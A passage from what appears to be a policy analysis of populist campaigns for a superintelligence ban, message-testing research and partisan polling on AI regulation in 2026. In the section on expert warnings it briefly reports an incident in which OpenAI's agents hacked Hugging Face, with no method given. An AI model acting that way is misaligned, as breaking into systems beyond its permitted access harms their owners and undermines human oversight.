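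Finally, the threat of a moratorium may have a radical flank effect, pushing the industry toward milder safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, warned in March that the White House was gambling on very limited regulation. If the gamble failed, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." Carson had an interest in making this argument, however, because his group wants the milder safeguards.

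### What it costs

#### Possible allies become enemies

Some of the executives whom populists attack have asked for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development three days before the Pro-Human Assembly, and the heads of three rival laboratories supported the idea. At the Assembly, Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who favor serious guardrails. That is fair criticism of the donors to Leading the Future, but the word "oligarchs" groups them with Anthropic, which had given $20 million to Carson's group.

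Campaigners can use Amodei's support, and the outside evaluators he has proposed, without trusting him. A consistent populist would find even this hard to accept, because compromise with a corrupt elite would look like betrayal.

Researchers seem less likely than executives to take offense at populist language. Coxon was willing to share a platform with Sanders and Bannon, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill even though its sponsors had announced it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Employees can think that term refers to their bosses rather than to them.

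Offending politicians is a more serious problem, because a ban needs their votes or signatures. Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing" in the same speech in which he asked him to negotiate with Xi. Ocasio-Cortez said in March that AI corporations were lobbying politicians "to sit back and do nothing". A senator who opposes a moratorium out of concern about China may hear this as an accusation of corruption.

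There is no clear case of a politician refusing to support restrictions because of populist language. Elizabeth Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, but she was already a prominent critic of billionaires, and more than 7% of her fundraising emails in 2026 mentioned AI. Her support is poor evidence of how a moderate would react.

#### Loss of control gets lost among other complaints

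In fundraising emails, campaigns adapt the message for donors. Of the 73 Democratic emails about AI in 2026, 63 presented it as a threat. The largest category, at 26%, concerned money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centers and energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs fourth at 12%. According to the analysis, Democrats are starting to talk about AI as the billionaires' latest project rather than as a safety issue.

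The sample is small, with only 73 emails, and 26% of them is about 19. The emails also reflect what campaigns think their donors want to read, which may differ from what persuades other voters. Still, someone who learned about AI only from these emails could easily conclude that higher taxes on billionaires would solve the problem.

#### Success may not prevent superintelligence

A supporter who joins the campaign because of electricity prices may leave once a company agrees to pay for its own power. In March the Trump administration invited technology executives to the White House to pledge that. Critics called the pledges unenforceable, but a binding version would address a major complaint about data centers without affecting the AI that companies build in them.

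Even a national moratorium would only partly address superintelligence. It would limit the growth of computing power in the United States, which would probably slow AI development somewhat. But companies could still train new models in existing data centers, move chips from serving customers to research, or build abroad where export rules allowed it.

Republican fundraising emails attacked technology companies heavily around 2021, mostly over social media censorship, but that anger never turned into a clear policy agenda. Today's populists at least have a specific law to demand in the Sanders–Casar bill.

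Trippenbach and colleagues think concern about present harms can still lead to laws that reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could produce independent audits, legal liability and compulsory testing before release, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They warn that these campaigns could instead stop at shallow measures such as age limits. Even with compulsory testing, a company could build a superintelligence.

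### What message tests show

No published experiment appears to have directly compared populist, expert and safety arguments for banning superintelligence, though several tests cover parts of the question.

Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

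The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality, the theme closest to economic populism, did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme in every demographic group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This method ranks messages against one another but does not measure how many people each one persuades, so a message could come last and still increase support for a ban. People may also misjudge what would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. A message about inequality also does not necessarily accuse anyone of corruption, so the result is only indirect evidence about populism.

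Blue Rose tested populist messages more directly, in survey experiments with more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026. It reports that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example script includes the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and a line about opposing politicians, "They work for the bots." ITIF objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis.

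The script also promises guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, so viewers may have liked those promises more than the attack on corporations. The script does not mention superintelligence. The experiments measured support for a party, which a video could raise without increasing support for a ban.

Tests of general campaign messages also don't show how voters respond to arguments about AI. The Nation (2026) reports that seven populist messages about the economy all outperformed two Republican messages, some only modestly. According to *kitchen table populism wins*, the best such populist message had a net positive rating even among Republicans, which suggests that economic populism can appeal across parties.

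#### Expert warnings and real incidents

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the most useful evidence about expert warnings. The firm held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to scripts.

The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's worries about catastrophe as a reason for people to worry too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified by the incident, which most of them had not heard of.

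The summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. The August script also differed in other ways, acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and calling AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people "dumber." The Hugging Face story is the most likely reason for the improvement, but a randomized experiment that changed only that story would be much better evidence.

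These results show a tension in the populist case, because Sanders attacks the leaders of AI companies while citing their admissions that they do not fully understand or control their technology. People can believe a damaging admission even from someone they distrust. But for conservatives, the account of what OpenAI's agents did seems to have worked better than the executives' opinions.

Both Engagious scripts began with present problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. Mixing the issues may therefore help introduce the danger, provided the message goes on to discuss it. The scripts ended by calling for safety rules, not a ban. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. That distrust could be a problem for a bill that creates a new federal department.

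Direct arguments about catastrophe also seem to have some effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms. The experiment did not test whether talk of jobs and billionaires reduces concern about catastrophe.

In a pilot study that Wilson posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterward, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation, including 32% who said they were much more supportive. People who have just read one side of an argument may say this to be agreeable, so the true effect was probably smaller.

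#### The missing test on officials

None of these tests measured how legislators, their staff or other officials respond to populist language. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that even ordinary surveys of political elites about AI are relatively rare. Officials may respond differently from voters, because an attack on people who block regulation could include the officials themselves.

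An experiment that compares requests for a ban and for mandatory standards could also test a populist and an expert version of each request. About 3,200 voters would be enough to detect a five-point effect of the language. Testing whether that effect was five points larger for a ban than for standards would take about four times as many. Even an experiment that included all 535 congressional offices could reliably detect only a language effect of about 12 points or more.

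## Is prohibition becoming a partisan issue?

Prohibition already looks partisan among politicians, but much less so among voters. The two sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill come from the progressive left, and President Trump, a Republican, wants to win the AI race. Yet when a pollster described the bill to voters in September 2026, support among Republicans was 63%, only nine points lower than among Democrats. Republican and Democratic voters differ more over data centers and over which politicians they trust with AI. Those differences predate the bill, but it could widen them.

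### How an issue becomes partisan

An issue usually becomes partisan in three steps. Party leaders take opposing positions, voters learn from news coverage which leader holds which position, and voters then adopt the view of the side they already support. They can do this without weighing the policy itself, because they need only a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied the last step using repeated interviews with the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Few voters switched to the candidate who agreed with them. Voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. If the same is true of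 AI, a Republican who favors a ban is unlikely to abandon Trump over it, but might stop supporting the ban after learning that Trump opposes it.

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) tested the effect of such cues. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, so the study could truthfully attribute either one to him. Republicans who heard that Trump held the liberal position became more supportive of it, and those who heard that he held the conservative position moved in that direction. Those most likely to follow him included strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics. Most voters are unfamiliar with superintelligence, which probably makes their opinions on it easier to change.

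Voters can also react against the other party. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) compared decades of American news coverage of climate change with trends in public opinion. Messages from Democratic politicians were common in that coverage, and Republicans grew more skeptical as they spread. Conservative groups and fossil fuel companies were casting doubt on climate science in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the skepticism came from each source. This is the most worrying of the three studies for campaigners who want a ban, since it implies that Republicans could turn against a ban because Sanders proposed it, even if their own leaders rarely mentioned the subject.

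### How far apart the parties are

The partisan gap depends heavily on the question. The table below includes two surveys from the University of Pennsylvania, the first of which is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. *Trump and AI* is a one-page summary of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 15 and 16 September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters ended on 5 October. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) and Yam News give the same party figures for that poll's question on regulation, and Yam News also gives party figures on data centers.

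| Poll, all 2026 | Question or proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Control exports of AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% | 11 (Republicans higher) | AI Policy Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | 2 (Republicans higher) | AI Policy Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | 1 | AI Policy Institute |
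| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 | AI Policy Institute |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% | 5 | AI Policy Institute |
| Unnamed pollster, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Data for Progress, released 9 September | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 63% | 9 | Common Dreams |
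| Annenberg, June–July | Opposes new data centers in own area | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg's topline report |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 5 October | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 | International Business Times |
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg's topline report |
| Annenberg, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg's topline report |
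| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 5 October | Limits on building data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 | Yam News |

The partisan gaps on safety in the AI Policy Institute's survey are so small that they may not be real. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference between the parties. The gap on export controls is probably real.

The ban divides the parties less than several milder ideas do. The nine-point gap on the Sanders–Casar bill is less than half the gap on "stricter government regulation". This may be partly because Republicans tend to distrust regulation in general, while a ban on a specific danger sounds less like bureaucracy. To answer the Annenberg question, people also had to judge what the government had done so far, which in 2026 partly meant judging Trump. A Republican might want strong safety rules and still hesitate to call Trump's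 government negligent.

Common Dreams does not report whether the poll question mentioned Sanders, which affects how much weight the 63% deserves. If it did, most Republicans supported a ban even after hearing that a democratic socialist had proposed it, which would be strong evidence that the issue is not becoming partisan. If it did not, the poll measured what Republicans think of the policy alone, and their support could fall once they learn that the bill is his.

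When the AI Policy Institute had likely voters choose between a ban and mandatory standards, at least 64% of each party chose standards, and the parties were only five points apart. The parties agree about the ban partly because most people in both would accept a weaker measure.

Republicans are more supportive than Democrats when a measure concerns national security. In the same survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing of the most capable models for national security risks, and 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. Democrats were more supportive of international coordination (55% to 49%). That difference is small, but it matters because a worldwide ban needs a treaty, and international coordination is the part of the campaign's program that Republicans like least.

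### How the gap changed during 2026

The two Annenberg surveys are the best evidence of change, because they used the same questions about four months apart and 1,241 people answered both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by three points among Democrats and by five among Republicans, so the gap narrowed from 24 points to 22. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done about the right amount fell from 38% to 31%.

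A two-point change is far too small to show that the parties are converging. Even the overall increase, from 65% to 68%, was not statistically significant. The change in the gap between parties has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the gap could have grown slightly or shrunk a good deal. The surveys do make a rapid split in the first half of the year unlikely.

They also offer a rough test of whether a progressive proposal drives Republicans away. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data center moratorium on 25 March, five days after the first survey ended. The share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area still rose from 39% to 54%, according to Annenberg's topline report. If Republicans had reacted against the sponsors, that share should have fallen or at least stalled. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%, so the gap between the parties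 narrowed from 18 points to 15.

This is limited evidence because many Republicans may never have heard of the moratorium, and because opposing a nearby data center is different from supporting a federal law against building them anywhere. People who can judge a data center by its noise or their electricity bill may judge a law by who proposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos results, only 43% of Republicans supported limits on construction, which fits that distinction.

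Other polls found that data centers became a more partisan issue over the same period. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opposition grew in both parties during the six months to July, but much faster among Democrats. In September, the Associated Press reported a similar pattern in concern about AI's effects on the environment. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). AI may therefore be taking on some of the existing partisanship of environmental issues. The same could happen to a ban campaign that relies on opposition to data centers to attract supporters.

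#### Polls taken after the bill

Both Annenberg surveys ended before Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Later polls do not repeat Annenberg's question, but none suggests a sudden split between the parties. In mid-September, 73% of Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. The Reuters/Ipsos poll began a week after Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill and Trump spoke at the United Nations. It found a 19-point gap on stricter regulation, close to the gap Annenberg found on a similar question in the summer.

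In the Quinnipiac poll of 24–27 September, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Even without a breakdown by party, this result indicates that opposition to the ban had not spread to this milder measure among most Republican voters. If Republicans made up only 30% of adults, and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, just over half of Republicans would still have supported them.

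*AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) reports that in October, majorities of both parties in Georgia supported government regulation of AI, although they differed more over data centers and surveillance cameras. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a survey published the day before the midterms that found distrust of large technology companies among voters of both parties.

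These polls cover only the first two months after the announcement, whereas the parties took many years to divide over climate change. A gradual partisan split would also be hard to detect. If Data for Progress repeated its question with another 1,300 voters, the gap between the parties would have to grow from nine points to about eighteen before the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whom voters trust to handle AI

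Voters have been slower to split along party lines on AI than on older issues. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. More than a fifth of each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI.

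A 65-point gap is still far larger than the five-point gaps on safety policies. Americans give partisan answers about AI when a pollster names two politicians, but not when the question is only about policy. An issue that was starting to become partisan would look roughly like this, with voters divided over the leaders but not yet over the leaders' policies.

For most of the year, neither party had a clear advantage. The Washington Times (2026) reports that voters in an early March NBC News poll trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. In April, a Fox News poll found that 51% of voters, including 13% of Republicans, thought Democrats would handle AI better, while 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

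By September, polls differed on whether either party had an advantage on AI. On 22 September, Rasmussen Reports, a pollster conservatives often cite, reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). But *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), written for a progressive polling project, reports that many Americans trusted neither party on AI and data centers. In the AP-NORC poll later in September, few people thought either party had an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Different answer options may explain much of the disagreement, because a "neither" option will attract people who would otherwise name a party without much conviction.

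Even a real Democratic advantage would not prove that AI safety has become a Democratic issue. Voters often trust one party more on a subject both parties care about, and Republicans can prefer the Democrats' record on AI without changing their own views about it. The advantage becomes a problem for campaigners if Republican politicians respond by attacking AI safety instead of competing with their own version of it.

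#### What Republicans think of Trump's AI policy

Many Republicans have no opinion of Trump's AI policy. In the mid-September poll, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of how he handled AI, while 42% were unsure and 18% disapproved. Asked what Trump cared about most in AI, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know.

At least 15% of Republicans must have preferred safety while believing that Trump preferred innovation. Others wanted safety and thought Trump did too. On Lenz's account, both groups and the large undecided group could change their minds once Trump's position becomes better known. Republican support for AI restrictions may look steady partly because not everyone knows his position yet.

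Awareness of Trump's position may be growing. In that September poll, 29% of all likely voters were unsure about his handling of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, which leaves 18% with no opinion (EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*). Differences between the pollsters could explain the drop, but the summits with Xi and the midterm campaign also gave voters more chances to hear about the subject.

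### Signs of coding among politicians and in the press

The Sanders–Casar bill has the features that usually start to make an issue partisan. Both sponsors are prominent progressives, no Republican has publicly joined them, and the president has the opposite priorities. News coverage then links each position to a person.

A September article in the conservative Daily Wire, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* (Stoll), describes the Trump administration as "firmly at odds" with Sanders's proposal. It contrasts the bill with a meeting of G20 officials in North Carolina, where technology executives urged governments to embrace AI. A Republican reader would learn from the article that Sanders wants the ban and Trump does not.

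But the article is not particularly hostile. The alarming phrase in its headline comes from the sponsors' summary, and Stoll explains Sanders's argument that companies cannot guarantee control of their systems. Stoll also describes the dispute as one between people who see AI as the future and people who fear it, rather than between left and right. The harsher criticism in the libertarian magazine Reason concerned the bill's definitions and would apply whoever had written the bill. Two articles are a small sample, but neither presents worry about superintelligence as left-wing.

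Progressive coverage also gives readers a partisan cue. Common Dreams stressed that the bill's appeal "spans the political spectrum" and gave the figure for Republicans. However, few Republicans read a site that promises "progressive opinion", and those who did might distrust the bill because the site was enthusiastic about it.

#### What works against coding

Republican politicians disagree about AI. Marsha Blackburn led the Senate effort to preserve state AI laws, Ron DeSantis wants restrictions on data centers, and Doug Fiefia of Utah won a primary after defying the White House over a transparency bill. None of them has endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, but their positions let Republican voters support AI regulation without feeling disloyal to the party.

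Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence alongside Susan Rice, so campaigners can truthfully tell either party's voters that people on their side want to prohibit superintelligence. The Statement had many more signatories from the right than the bill has Republican sponsors. Campaigners who don't want prohibition to look partisan therefore have reason to cite the Statement first.

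Democrats are also divided. Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data center moratorium, and most of the party's possible presidential candidates avoided endorsing it. For now, voters can more easily associate a ban with Sanders's wing of the party than with Democrats as a whole. That may change during the 2028 primaries, when candidates compete for progressive votes. If the Democratic nominee endorsed a ban and the Republican nominee opposed it, voters would get a much clearer cue than they have had so far.

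In Britain, members of several parties signed the letter supporting Alex Sobel's ban bill. A Labour government had also rejected a Labour MP's bill, which makes it hard for voters to tell which party supports a ban.

### Would the parties divide without a ban campaign?

The order of events suggests that the ban campaign is not the main cause of the existing partisan gap. Annenberg found a 24-point gap over regulation by March 2026, six months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The Statement was already public, but it is unlikely to have caused such a large gap because it had supporters from both parties. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, before the Statement appeared, majorities across partisan groups wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety.

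Trump's position would probably divide the parties somewhat even if nobody had proposed a ban. He has opposed much milder rules, and EconoTimes quotes him as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Voters who accept that have to decide whether they trust Trump, and Americans split on that almost entirely along party lines. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that such a statement could change Republicans' opinions.

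One case shows the limits of Trump's influence on Republicans. His 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a provision to block state AI laws. After a year of argument, only 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI, compared with 16% of Democrats. The other Republicans may not have known the position was Trump's, or they may have cared more about states' rights, which Republican politicians also defended.

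Industry money could make the issue more partisan or less. The rival networks Leading the Future and Public First each support both Democrats and Republicans, which tends to keep both parties divided over regulation. But opponents of regulation could benefit from a partisan split, because a Senate divided along party lines rarely passes major laws. To create one, they would only need to advertise Sanders's support for a ban to Republican voters.

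Advocating a ban can therefore make the issue more partisan even if it didn't make it partisan in the first place. It gives Trump and other opponents an easy target, and it draws attention to a polarizing politician. A survey experiment could separate these effects from Trump's own influence. Researchers would describe the same ban to everyone, then tell randomly chosen groups that Sanders and Casar sponsor it, that Trump opposes it, or that Bannon and Beck have called for a prohibition. A fourth group would hear nothing about who supports or opposes it.

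If Republican support fell mainly among people who heard about Sanders, campaigners would have good reason to look for other sponsors, but if it fell mainly among those who heard about Trump, changing sponsors would help little. Afterward, the researchers would ask everyone about mandatory safety standards. If support for standards fell among Republicans who had heard about Sanders's ban, that would be direct evidence that ban advocacy harms AI safety more widely.

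### Are milder proposals safer?

Milder proposals are not always less partisan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, wearing masks was less demanding than closing businesses, but Americans split over masks by party once their leaders took different sides. In polls on AI, stricter regulation in general divides the parties more than a ban on superintelligence does. Partisan division seems to depend at least as much on what leaders say about a policy as on how strict it is.

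Mandatory standards do have the important advantage that Trump could accept them. He has already announced a voluntary agreement that includes outside safety assessments, and a law making those assessments compulsory would go further in the same direction. Republican voters could support such a law without believing that Trump's whole approach was wrong, whereas a permanent ban would contradict that approach.

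Republicans already support some standards more than Democrats do, including testing models for national security risks and protecting them from hackers. Both measures could reduce the danger from advanced AI. But if campaigners built a policy entirely around rivalry with China, they would strengthen the main argument against stopping.

A different weakness of the 2025 Statement is that it would lift the prohibition only after a broad scientific consensus on safety. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI itself is not a polarized issue. A conditional ban might start with bipartisan support and become partisan later, when people had to decide whether to believe scientists who said the conditions had been met.

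A Republican sponsor would probably do more than milder wording to keep a proposal from becoming partisan. Greg Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement partly to find one. If a prominent Republican joined, voters would see support from both parties, and Trump would find it harder to dismiss the bill as a progressive cause. If no Republican joined even a narrow ban, they would more likely be objecting to prohibition itself, or to the bill's sponsors, than to the length of the original bill.
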